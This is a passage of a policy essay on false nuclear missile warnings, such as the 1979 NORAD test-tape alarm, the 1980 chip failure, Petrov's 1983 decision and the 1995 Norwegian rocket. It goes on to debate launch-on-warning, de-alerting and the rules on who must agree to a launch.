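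Context used this way mostly protects against false alarms in calm periods. During a crisis it makes false alarms easier to believe, because people already expect an attack. An analyst who raises their prior estimate of an attack's probability because of a crisis, and then treats the crisis as confirmation of the alarm, counts the same evidence twice.

Judging a warning by its context also requires people who monitor that context. During the Cold War, watch teams tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, which made it easier to tell an exercise from preparations for war. Chambers and colleagues think this vigilance has weakened since then.

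### Asking the suspected attacker

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct communications link, in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1976 protocol, in force from March 1977, updated the 1971 revision of the hotline agreement and covered the urgent messages known as NUCFLASH. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

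Asking the other government directly can clear up an accident, a test or an unauthorised launch, since a government that has lost control of a missile has good reason to admit it. Asking is much less useful against a deliberate surprise attack, because a government would deny the attack whether or not it had launched one. The hotline has carried written messages, and drafting, sending, translating and answering them could easily use up the president's share of the half-hour.

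Countries can avoid the delay by exchanging information beforehand. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of their long-range missiles. An analyst who has been told the place and time of a launch can explain its detection immediately. This doesn't work if the notice fails to reach the analyst. An attacker could also, in principle, announce a test as cover, although a test of one or two missiles would hide only a very small attack.

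### A test scenario on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Operators had seen false warnings before, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that this one looked like a strike meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared at all four command posts, so it didn't look like a local glitch.

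The four posts agreed because they all displayed the same error. Software used to test NORAD's computers by simulating an attack had got into the live warning display, and the false attack had spread from there to the other posts. Going back to the sensors was the check that worked. After six minutes without confirmation from the satellites, officials decided that no immediate action was necessary.

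By then, ten fighters had taken off, bomber crews had gone to their aircraft, and the president's flying command post had left without him. The alarm also nearly reached him by telephone. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, who heard the story from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

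This account is second-hand, and its numbers don't match those in another National Security Archive publication, which has 1,400 missiles on the screens. If it is broadly right, Brzezinski had already made up his mind by the time the check succeeded, so the second sensor stopped the alarm rather than the judgement of the last person before the president.

Nobody ever established exactly what went wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of testing and analysis had not reproduced the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new computer system, but the Air Force accepted it in September 1979, two months before the alarm. The main reform was a separate test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain. It began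 work in September 1980, so crews no longer had to test software on the computers used to detect an attack.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon officials drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the draft gratuitously insulting and also worried about American complacency over false alerts. The exchange came after the danger had passed, but it suggests that hostile governments may have trouble reassuring each other by message within a few minutes.

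### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, while his staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles.

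Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

- The sensors themselves had detected nothing.
- The numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The first reason depended on all four posts receiving data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles, as well as NORAD's own analysis. SAC therefore had two separate displays of the same supposed attack, and only the one fed by NORAD showed missiles.

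The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. This message had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their own computers were sending.

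The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Standard procedure for such a conference also called for preparing the Pacific Command's flying command post for take-off, and the plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was nothing to respond to.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but officers handled the incident without calling a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Investigators eventually blamed the chip, although the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had told Carter that the chip had not failed again when tested.

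Besides replacing a chip, NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added error checks to its messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. The command posts kept voice lines permanently open so they could identify false displays quickly. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. According to GAO, these changes, together with the new test centre and procedures, cost more than $16 million.

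Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray false data had come first. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews decided that the data were wrong. Crews trained to discount a display that contradicts itself might discount a real attack that arrived during a malfunction, and an enemy who knew this could cause the malfunction on purpose.

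### Five missiles from a new satellite system, 1983

American and Soviet leaders were unusually suspicious of each other in 1983. A secret 1990 report by a presidential intelligence board concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" that year, as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

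Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether to believe it. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators reportedly traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an angle the satellite's designers had not allowed for. Engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit.

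Petrov's first reason was sensible, but it wouldn't apply to every attack. A small strike meant to kill the leadership or cut the command network would have looked much like the one on his screen. His third reason was weak during the first minutes, because radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States. Dual phenomenology would have confirmed or ruled out an attack only later in the supposed missiles' flight.

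Most public information about the night comes from interviews with Petrov and the recollections of a retired Soviet general, which outsiders can't check against the Soviet records. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, but nobody knows whether they would have.

### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

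On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was bigger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and its early flight resembled that of an American submarine missile. Such a missile could have reached Russia in roughly ten minutes. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that linked him to his commanders, for the first time.

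Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Tracking did work as a check, showing within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The political context probably helped too, since relations with the United States were fairly good and a single missile made little sense as an attack.

Norway and Russia afterwards improved the handling of such notices. In 2000, the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers of both countries would share launch data as they came in, but it never opened. It would have combined two of the checks, because the officers could have compared data from both countries' sensors and asked each other questions in person.

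### A drill that reached the public, 2018

On 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed a ballistic missile warning that ended with the words "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected a missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the American alert system, traced the message to an unannounced drill during a shift change at the state's emergency management agency. A supervisor had played a recorded call that included the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise, but the one at the alert terminal said he had believed it was real. He chose the live alert and clicked "yes" at the software's confirmation prompt.

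During Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018, a missile from North Korea would have taken about twenty minutes to arrive. That left time for a second person to check the warning before the state's emergency management agency sent it out, but the agency's procedures did not require this. The software prompted the employee sending the alert to confirm it, which was no real check because the same person was repeating the same judgement. The US military command for the Pacific confirmed within a few minutes that there had been no launch. The agency still took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, because it had not prepared one.

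Afterwards, the agency required two people to approve both test and live alerts, and it created a ready-made cancellation message. The two-person rule would very probably have prevented this error, since the officer's colleagues knew about the drill. The rule would help less if the recording misled everyone. Being able to cancel an alert quickly helps in both cases.

### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops. Iranian forces were expecting American retaliation, and airliners were still leaving Tehran's international airport.

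According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the crew had moved their mobile launcher and not realigned its radar with north. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared on their screen to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He received no reply, classified the aircraft as a threat and fired. If he could not reach the centre, the rules did not allow him to fire without an order.

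The finding that the operator lacked authorisation is fairly credible because it is an admission against the interest of the Iranian armed forces. The reason for the lost link is much less clear. Days after the crash, a senior commander said that communications had been disrupted and that the operator had had about ten seconds to decide. The civilian investigators depended on the military for information about what happened inside the unit. In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown in advance, but it criticised Iran for supporting its account with so little evidence.

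According to the official account, three checks failed in less than a minute. The launcher's crew misread the data because of the alignment error, the conference never took place, and the political context made an attack seem likely. There was a sound rule for what to do if the link was lost, but the launcher could fire without an order. The best-known reform, Canada's Safer Skies initiative, did not deal with this. It aims to keep airliners away from conflict zones, which protects passengers from a mistaken launcher crew but doesn't help the crew recognise an airliner.

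### Were the missile alarms close calls?

Chambers and colleagues argue that crews correctly identified all past false missile warnings before any required a presidential decision on nuclear use. They cite French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais's 2017 review of alleged close calls. They add that later safeguards have made a mistaken assessment less likely, and that a president who received one would rarely have good reason to launch. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the false warnings of June 1980 were a failure of the electronics rather than the people, and that the United States was never close to nuclear war.

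Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Blair explain the alarms differently, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Sagan treats them as normal accidents, failures that complex systems can be expected to produce. He argues that they could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with them, or if relations had been tenser. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and so avoided asking why one small fault could have such wide effects. Blair thinks that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when the option to launch under attack became part of war planning.

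The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the events than about what happened. One side considers an alarm that crews dismissed a success for the checks, while the other adds that similar alarms could end worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists compares the record with that of the space shuttle. Before the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it near 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually had two fatal accidents in 135 flights.

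A clean record is more reassuring when it contains more serious tests. If the 147 American conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980 count as real tests, a record without failures is consistent, at the usual 95% standard, with a failure rate of up to about 2% per conference. If only the six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983 count, the rate could be as high as 39%. These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably far lower, but six successes are too few to show that the checks are reliable.

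The public record is also incomplete, especially for Russia. Nobody outside the US government knew of a false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published a memorandum about it in 2012, and details of the alarm remain classified. Marsh wrote in 1985 that there had been no false alarms since 1980. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued, although none had led to an alert. Both could be right, because Marsh did not count incidents that NORAD resolved by routine procedures.

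Tertrais and the IDA team are right about the American alarms now public, since none of them came to a presidential decision. Their claim does not hold for Russia, where the warning about the Norwegian rocket did reach the president. The American cases show that the checks can catch a single fault when tension is moderate. None of the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a launch, which somewhat supports the optimists. But the evidence is thinnest for an alarm that occurs in a severe crisis and coincides with a second fault or a missile test. Sagan worries about this case, and it is the one in which a mistake is most likely.

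Luck and competence are hard to separate in these incidents. In June 1980, the crews were competent, but they also had a direct line to the sensors that bypassed the faulty equipment. Brown told Carter that other malfunctions would probably cause more false alerts and that "human safeguards" would stop them from doing irreversible harm. People are a good safeguard when they can check the alarm against an independent source, because otherwise they rely on the same bad data as the computer.

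### Weapons that only one sensor can see

Dual phenomenology works well for ballistic missiles, which burn brightly at launch and then climb high enough for distant radars to track them. Other weapons are harder to confirm. A cruise missile's small engine gives off little heat for satellites to detect, and the missile flies low, below the view of most ground radars. A hypersonic glide vehicle rises on a rocket that satellites can see, but it then flies lower than a ballistic warhead and can change course, so radars detect it late and its target is hard to predict.

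Chambers and colleagues warned in 2019 that these weapons could reduce the time available for a response, and that the means to detect and track them were many years away. In 2015, the Pentagon had suspended a programme that had some ability to detect cruise missiles. The United States has since begun launching satellites designed to follow hypersonic weapons for more of their flight. These satellites also use infrared sensors, so they improve the first kind of evidence but do not provide a second kind.

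A second sensor that rarely detects a weapon is also less useful for exposing false alarms. In the worked example, a second sensor that detected nothing cut the probability of an attack during a crisis from 50% to 1%. If that sensor could detect only 10% of real attacks instead of 99%, the probability would fall only to about 47%. A country that kept a strict two-sensor rule would then fail to confirm most real attacks of this kind, but dropping the rule would mean relying on a single sensor just when the warning was hardest to interpret.

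An enemy can create the same problem by attacking the sensors. Hart and Goldwater expected submarine missiles to destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in a nuclear war. Chambers and colleagues point out that a conventional war might already have damaged them before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. A radar that stops reporting could have failed or been destroyed by an enemy, and these call for very different responses.

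Hackers could also insert false data, which Chambers and colleagues list as a newer source of false alarms. The effect could resemble the 1979 incident, when data showing a realistic attack entered one computer and appeared at every command post. The direct sensor feeds showed that the warning was false. An intruder who could also alter those feeds would defeat both checks at once. The sensors' different physics would not help, because the false data would enter after the physical measurement.

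Commanders can decide in advance how to act when a sensor is out. They could allow reversible precautions, such as moving bombers, on a warning from one remaining sensor, but still require warnings from two for a launch. During an outage, the country would then have to ride out any attack it could not confirm. How dangerous that is depends on how well its forces and command network would survive and how long its leaders could safely delay a decision.

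## How to give decision-makers more time

A government can give decision-makers more time by wasting fewer of the minutes it has, learning of an attack sooner, or reducing the harm from a late response. It can also give up prompt launch, either by adopting a rule against it or by changing its weapons so that they cannot be launched quickly. Chambers and colleagues assessed all of these options for the Pentagon and recommended most of them, but advised against giving up prompt launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to give it up, whatever Russia does.

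### Using the same minutes better

The mildest measures prepare people without changing the weapons. Chambers and colleagues propose a "nuclear crisis compendium", a handbook for officials to open at the start of a conflict with a nuclear-armed country. For each such country, it would describe the weapons, the ways its leaders might use them, the decisions that could reach the president and the information needed for each. It would also record which kinds of response the president would or would not consider, so that planners don't spend time in a crisis preparing options the president will reject. Writing it would force government departments to think these questions through early in each administration.

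A president could use the same preparation to decide how likely an attack must be before a launch makes sense. That question is very hard to face for the first time with eight minutes left.

Launch crews and duty officers rehearse constantly, but most of the senior advisers a president would turn to have had little exposure to the procedure. Chambers and colleagues suggest briefing them during presidential transitions or running a table-top exercise for them every year. If the president can't attend, a former elected official or a close confidant could play the part. Staff have already rewritten the scripts for emergency conferences to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation. Chambers and colleagues also recommend shorter summaries in language that politicians use, dependable links to advisers wherever they are, and a visual display to supplement the voice or video call.

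These measures save time that would otherwise go on explanations, but they don't extend the time available for a decision. If an adviser needs two minutes of background in an eight-minute window, a quarter of the time is gone. The public version of the study gives no figures for the minutes saved and describes many of its conclusions as subjective.

The exercises require little, mainly the time of very busy people. An official who attends only one exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis, and news of a poor performance could leak and embarrass the government. A smoother procedure could also make it easier to launch by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes Lee Butler, a general who commanded Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, as saying that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers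 and colleagues want conferences that put no pressure on the president to decide. Organisers could test for such pressure by including false alarms in the exercises and recording how often the person playing the president launches.

### Learning earlier

A country preparing a nuclear attack would try to hide it, but it would probably give some signs, such as unusual movements of missile units or orders that others could intercept. Analysts can recognise these signs only if they know how those forces normally operate. According to Chambers and colleagues, this kind of intelligence could add more decision time than better missile detection would. It could give officials hours or days to prepare options and gather advisers before any sensor detected a launch.

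Intelligence agencies would have to take people and equipment away from other work, and they might read too much into what they saw. Chambers and colleagues consider the risk of overinterpretation manageable because signs of attack preparations would lead officials to plan rather than launch. The signs alone would not lead to a launch, but they would raise officials' estimate of the probability of an attack, so a mistaken report of preparations could make a later false alarm much more convincing.

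The study concludes that even perfect missile sensors would give decision-makers only seconds or minutes more, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the launch at minute 1, so instant detection would save a minute at most. At the rate in the worked example, an extra minute of checking would expose about 16% of the remaining false alarms. Chambers and colleagues suggest that the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms and protecting the sensors from hackers.

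They make an exception for missiles aimed at the president, especially cruise missiles fired from close to the coast. A few more minutes of warning might let the president escape, and a president who expects to survive has less reason to launch at once.

The study also recommends faster assessment after a nuclear strike in a regional war. Officials could agree in advance on what they would need to know, such as the damage, the state of both sides' forces and the enemy's likely motive. The missile sensors would supply only part of this information, and gathering the rest from scattered sources could take much of the time available to choose a response.

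### Making it less costly to wait

A president who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to launch before impact. The United States has already reduced what it would lose by putting only one warhead on each silo missile, so that an attacker has to use at least one warhead for each one it destroys. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile, which would be harder to hit, but chose to replace the existing missiles with new ones in silos. Chambers and colleagues suggest designing the replacement so that a mobile version remains possible, although it would be expensive and politically unpopular. Practising sending more submarines to sea and moving bombers in a crisis is cheaper, but other countries may mistake these movements for preparations to attack.

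Weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order their launch. Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) recounts Blair's argument that both superpowers spent heavily on survivable weapons but left their command networks too fragile to direct those weapons after an attack. Their leaders would therefore face strong pressure to launch on warning, whatever their official policy. Chambers and colleagues also give priority to a tougher NC3 network, because a conventional war, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites might damage it before any nuclear strike. They say the American system has suffered from "years of neglect". In 2018 the Pentagon put STRATCOM's commander in charge of the whole network, which until then had no clear structure of authority.

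A robust network could remove the half-hour deadline by letting a president decide hours after an attack, but it would be very expensive and take years to build. Ford, a former American arms-control official, thinks that stronger command networks and better missile defences could together make ride-out a credible choice without changing how quickly missiles can launch. He expects no significant loss of deterrence.

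That seems right for command networks but doubtful for missile defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that the Chinese military wanted its missiles on alert partly because it feared that American defences and accurate weapons would prevent it from retaliating. So a defence that gave an American president more time to decide could lead Chinese leaders to give themselves less.

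Non-nuclear weapons can also relieve pressure on a president. If a conventional missile could destroy a mobile launcher within minutes, the president would not need a nuclear weapon for that target. Chambers and colleagues think this would help in a limited number of regional conflicts. It would not help against a massive attack on American silos, and rivals might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

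### Ruling out launch on warning by policy

A president can keep missiles ready to fire and still adopt a rule never to fire them before incoming weapons hit. The strictest version forbids retaliation until a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. The Canadian Pugwash Group calls this "retaliatory launch only after detonation". It works because a false alarm never produces an explosion, no matter how many sensors share the fault that caused it.

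The rule needs no change to the weapons, and it gives leaders the rest of the missiles' flight time and as long afterwards as the command network lasts. The country must accept losing any silo missiles that the attack destroys. A single explosion could come from an accident or an unauthorised launch, so the rule should treat a detonation as necessary but not sufficient for retaliation. Leaders could still misread a real but limited attack.

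Decades ago, American officials gave many of the reasons for a rule against firing missiles on warning alone, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). A White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration called firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. In 1970, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in arms talks with the Soviet Union, asked whether governments should plan to fire missiles solely on signals that might be wrong.

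Other officials wanted the ability to launch before impact without a commitment to use it. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, argued that the United States should have this ability so that no attacker could count on destroying its missiles in their silos. They advised against declaring this as policy and did not think saving the silo missiles was important enough to require such a launch. At a National Security Council meeting that December, the head of the arms control agency, Fred Iklé, called launch on warning accident-prone. The secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Soviet leaders unsure whether the United States would do it.

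A Pentagon study in 1978 likewise found that the capability might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as an alternative to modernising the missile force. To rely on it, the president and every potential successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly. The option entered the American war plan anyway, on 1 October 1979. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had accepted it as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. Odom objected that autumn that the warning systems could not reliably show whether the silos were under attack, that many of the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. In the 1980s, planners extended the option beyond silo missiles to bombers and submarines.

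This history is a good argument for an explicit rule, because an ambiguous policy may keep an enemy uncertain but also leaves a country's own crews expecting the order. Officials who valued the option mainly for its effect on Moscow still had to plan and train for it, and Blair recalled practising such launches a hundred times as a young officer.

A president could adopt the rule in secret and stay ambiguous in public, but Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that adversaries would find out. A leak would leave the United States in roughly the same position as an open declaration, except that allies might resent not being told. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong objection only if an open declaration would do serious harm. Secrecy also gives up a possible benefit, since the Union of Concerned Scientists hoped an announcement might persuade China to keep its own missiles off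 alert.

Even an open declaration would leave an attacker uncertain, because the missiles would still be ready and a president could break the rule. That uncertainty would preserve some of the deterrence that defenders of prompt launch want, but the rule might not restrain a frightened president, who would still be able to launch.

### What the nuclear powers keep ready

In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that the United States and Russia each kept about 900 nuclear warheads on missiles ready for launch. The American share included nearly all of the 450 silo missiles then in service and a similar number of warheads on four or five submarines within range of their targets. The silo missiles could launch within a couple of minutes of a president's decision, and the submarine missiles within 15 minutes. Bombers had been off alert since 1991 and needed up to a day. The Biden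 administration's 2022 nuclear policy review kept the option of launching under attack.

Most Russian warheads on high alert were thought to be on missiles in silos. According to the National Security Archive, President Vladimir Putin's statements in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of retaliating on warning. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits launch on warning but does not require it, allowing nuclear use when the government has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russian territory.

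China has changed the most. In 2016 it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not launch any quickly. Since then, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described new silo fields, warning satellites and exercises in launching on warning. These reports are an adversary's assessment, but the new silos and satellites are hard to explain if China still meant to keep every warhead in storage. A third country with silos and a new warning system would add another source of false alarms, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that new systems have tended to produce more of them.

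### Building in a delay

Unlike a rule, de-alerting makes it impossible for a president to launch quickly. Global Zero's 2012 commission, chaired by the retired general James Cartwright, proposed giving leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat before any launch. Measures to create a delay differ in how quickly crews can undo them and how easily another country can check them.

| Measure | How it prevents a launch | Time to undo | Can others verify it? |
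|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switch in each silo | Stops the first-stage motor from igniting | About half a day to two days for 450 missiles | With difficulty |
| Heavy barrier over each silo | Blocks the missile's way out | Relatively long | Fairly easily |
| Warheads in separate storage | Leaves the missile with nothing to deliver | Relatively long | Fairly easily |

The switch already exists to protect maintenance workers from a launch while they are inside. When President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert in 1991, crews used the switch to disable all of them within two days. Blair later estimated that half a day could be enough, and that reversing the process would take about as long. The first missiles would be ready well before the last, so the switch delays a large launch much more than a small one.

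The 1991 operation showed that de-alerting is practical, but it provides little evidence of how de-alerting affects deterrence. Ford points out that both countries mostly de-alerted weapons they no longer needed, while keeping powerful forces on alert. Neither country has tried de-alerting its whole arsenal while still depending on it.

A physical delay protects against accidental and unauthorised launches as well as a hasty president. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Blair warned that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch. If the switches in those silos had been set to safe, no signal from a fault or an intruder could have launched the missiles, but a policy against launching on warning would not have prevented such a launch.

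### Whether deterrence needs a quick launch

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that deterrence depends on an attacker expecting devastating retaliation, however long it takes to arrive. Russia can't find American submarines at sea, so it would expect retaliation even if every silo-based missile were off alert. A 2012 Pentagon study supports this, concluding that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage from a first strike, mainly because of the submarines. The Union adds that prompt launch isn't needed to deter a rational Russian leader and wouldn't deter an irrational one.

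Chambers and colleagues answer that the ability to launch quickly makes a first strike harder to plan, because Russian commanders could not be sure of destroying the missiles on the ground or of having time to persuade American leaders to back down. They are concerned about a long war in which Russian leaders come to believe that a massive nuclear exchange is inevitable and that striking first would leave them better off. A leader in that position could be rational and still hard to deter, so the Union's division of leaders into rational and irrational is too simple.

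Silo missiles would keep some of their benefit if they were off alert. An attacker would still have to aim at hundreds of silos, because any missile left intact could be used later. But the attacker would no longer have to wonder whether the silos would be empty when the warheads arrived. Chambers and colleagues themselves say that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large part of the American force without dramatic progress in tracking submarines. While that remains true, prompt launch adds little to deterrence, though it would matter much more if submarines became easy to find.

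Supporters of prompt launch also think that giving it up would weaken allies' confidence in American protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that allies worry about whether the United States would retaliate on their behalf at all, which has little to do with speed. It reports broad support in Japan for taking missiles off alert, based on its own conversations with officials there. Neither side offers strong evidence on this point.

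Two official reviews had earlier sided with the defenders of prompt launch. In 2009, a bipartisan commission led by two former defence secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, rejected de-alerting. It instead wanted both presidents to have more decision time and better information, and it judged the risk of accidental war relatively low because tensions had eased. Barack Obama had promised during his campaign to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the silo missiles on alert. It warned that reducing their alert level "could reduce crisis stability". Chambers and colleagues restate this warning but change "could" to "would".

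They endorsed both verdicts in 2019, arguing that the risk of accidental war had not grown and that international security had worsened. The second point weakens their case for relying on the commission, which had called the risk low because relations with Russia were good. The Union also saw tension rising but reached the opposite conclusion, because leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm when they expect an attack. By December 2015 Perry had also grown more worried, saying that land-based missiles were "simply too easy to launch on bad information".

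### A race to re-alert

The best argument against de-alerting concerns what would happen in a crisis before any alarm sounds. Advocates measure decision time from the warning of an attack. Ford argues for also counting the time from the start of a crisis until a leader feels forced to do something that an opponent could take for preparation to strike. De-alerting could shorten that period, because a leader who wants weapons ready by a certain day has to start preparing them earlier:

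latest time to start re-alerting = expected time of danger − time needed to re-alert

If leaders feared a war in five days and their weapons needed three days to become ready, the upper end of Global Zero's range, they would have to start preparing them on day two. With missiles already on alert, they could negotiate for all five days without taking that step. The other side would see the preparations and start its own, and whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany's war plan required its army to move before Russia had finished mobilising.

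The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that a government that has removed launch on warning from its war plans has no reason to re-alert, so a race "could not occur". This is too confident, because crews could reverse the safety switches within a day or two, and a president under pressure might order them to do so despite the plan. But the Union is right that the objection depends on the war plan. In the example, leaders have to act on day two only if they need the silo-based missiles on day five. If they are prepared to ride out an attack and retaliate from submarines, they can leave those missiles off alert.

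Ford's objection is much stronger against de-alerting everything, as Global Zero proposed, than against the Union's plan to de-alert only silo missiles. If the United States de-alerted only its silo missiles and Russia then won the race and destroyed them all, Russia would gain very little, because it would still face roughly 450 warheads on submarines already within range, according to the Union's 2016 figures. If the submarines were off alert too, being ready a day earlier could be a real advantage, depending on how many of them were safely at sea.

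Staggered delays also reduce the advantage of being ready first. If all of a country's missiles become ready at the same moment, a rival that is twelve hours ahead briefly faces no ready missiles. If a tenth become ready every twelve hours, the same lead gives the rival an advantage of only a tenth of the force. Ford reports Blair's related argument that readiness would probably rise in phases, and that weapons already on alert, together with invulnerable ones off alert, would steady the crisis. Ford takes this as a concession that keeping some forces ready is stabilising. Ford is right, but submarines could provide those ready forces without any silo missiles on alert.

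Verification could also prompt a race to re-alert, because a country that can see when the other has de-alerted can also see when it starts to reverse the process. Without verification, each country may suspect the other of cheating and secretly keep some of its own weapons ready. In Ford's worst case, both cheat and each believes the other has not, so one strikes first and meets an immediate response it did not expect. Equal delays would also be hard to arrange, because a submarine might have to return to port to collect its warheads, which would take much longer than resetting a switch in a silo.

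These difficulties apply mainly to an agreement between countries. A government that de-alerted its silo missiles on its own, because it did not need to launch them quickly, would not depend on Russian compliance. Chambers and colleagues find a joint arrangement more attractive and possibly worth pursuing, but they doubt Russia would accept one limited to land-based missiles, because Russia depends on those more than the United States does.

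Their argument about crises also fits poorly with some of their other advice. They recommend preparing to send more submarines to sea and make bombers harder to hit when tension rises, which an opponent could also see as a step towards war. But these movements protect weapons from attack, so they reduce the pressure to fire early. Re-alerting a silo missile only makes it possible to fire it before it is hit.

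Chambers and colleagues also expect crews to lose skill if they stop training for daily readiness, and to make more mistakes when the missiles return to alert. An incident in August 2007 provides some support for this. Airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and nobody noticed for 36 hours. American bombers had been off nuclear alert for sixteen years by then. One incident can't show that taking the bombers off alert caused the carelessness, but a government that de-alerts its missiles should plan to keep testing the crews.

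A declared rule against launching silo missiles before a detonation seems the best of the stronger options for a country with submarines at sea and a command network that would survive an attack. The country would not have to put missiles back on alert in a crisis, and adding the safety switches would make the rule harder to break. If the command network is fragile, the rule could leave the country unable to retaliate, so its government should strengthen the network first.

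## Who must agree before a response is ordered

American procedure gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so a president would not need anyone's consent to break a rule against launching before a detonation. The main alternative is concurrence, in which one or more other officials must agree before an order is valid.

### Two people to launch, one to order

In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers each compare the codes in an order with codes from a locked safe. They must then turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate. This two-person rule keeps a single officer from launching missiles out of malice, madness or error. The rule does not apply to the order itself. Singh (2018) points out in *Unchecked and Unbalanced* that one person is responsible for ordering a launch, though executing it takes at least two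 officers.

The crews can verify that an order is authentic. They don't see the warning data or hear the president's reasons, so they can't correct a president who believes a false alarm.

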